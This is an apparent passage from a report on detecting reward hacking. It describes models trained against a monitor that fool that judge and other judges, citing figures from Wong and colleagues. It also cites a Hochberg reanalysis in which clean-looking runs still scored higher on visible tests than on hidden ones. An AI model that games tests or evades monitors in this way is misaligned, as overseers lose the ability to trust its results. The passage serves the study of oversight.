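The drawback is that developers can't use the better monitor to train the model. The test also assumes that both monitors are equally good at catching open cheats and have similar false-alarm rates. It fails if the model's tricks work on both monitors, which Wong and colleagues found can happen. Training against one judge reduced that judge's accuracy by 43 percent and reduced the accuracy of three other judges, not used in the training, by 30 to 34 percent.

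An independent check should therefore use different evidence, such as whether the program passes tests the model has never seen. Of the published runs Hochberg reanalyzed, 67 looked clean both on the trained model's internal activity and when the original model read the same answers. In 33 of those 67, the pass rate on the visible test was still more than 10 percentage points higher than on all the tests.
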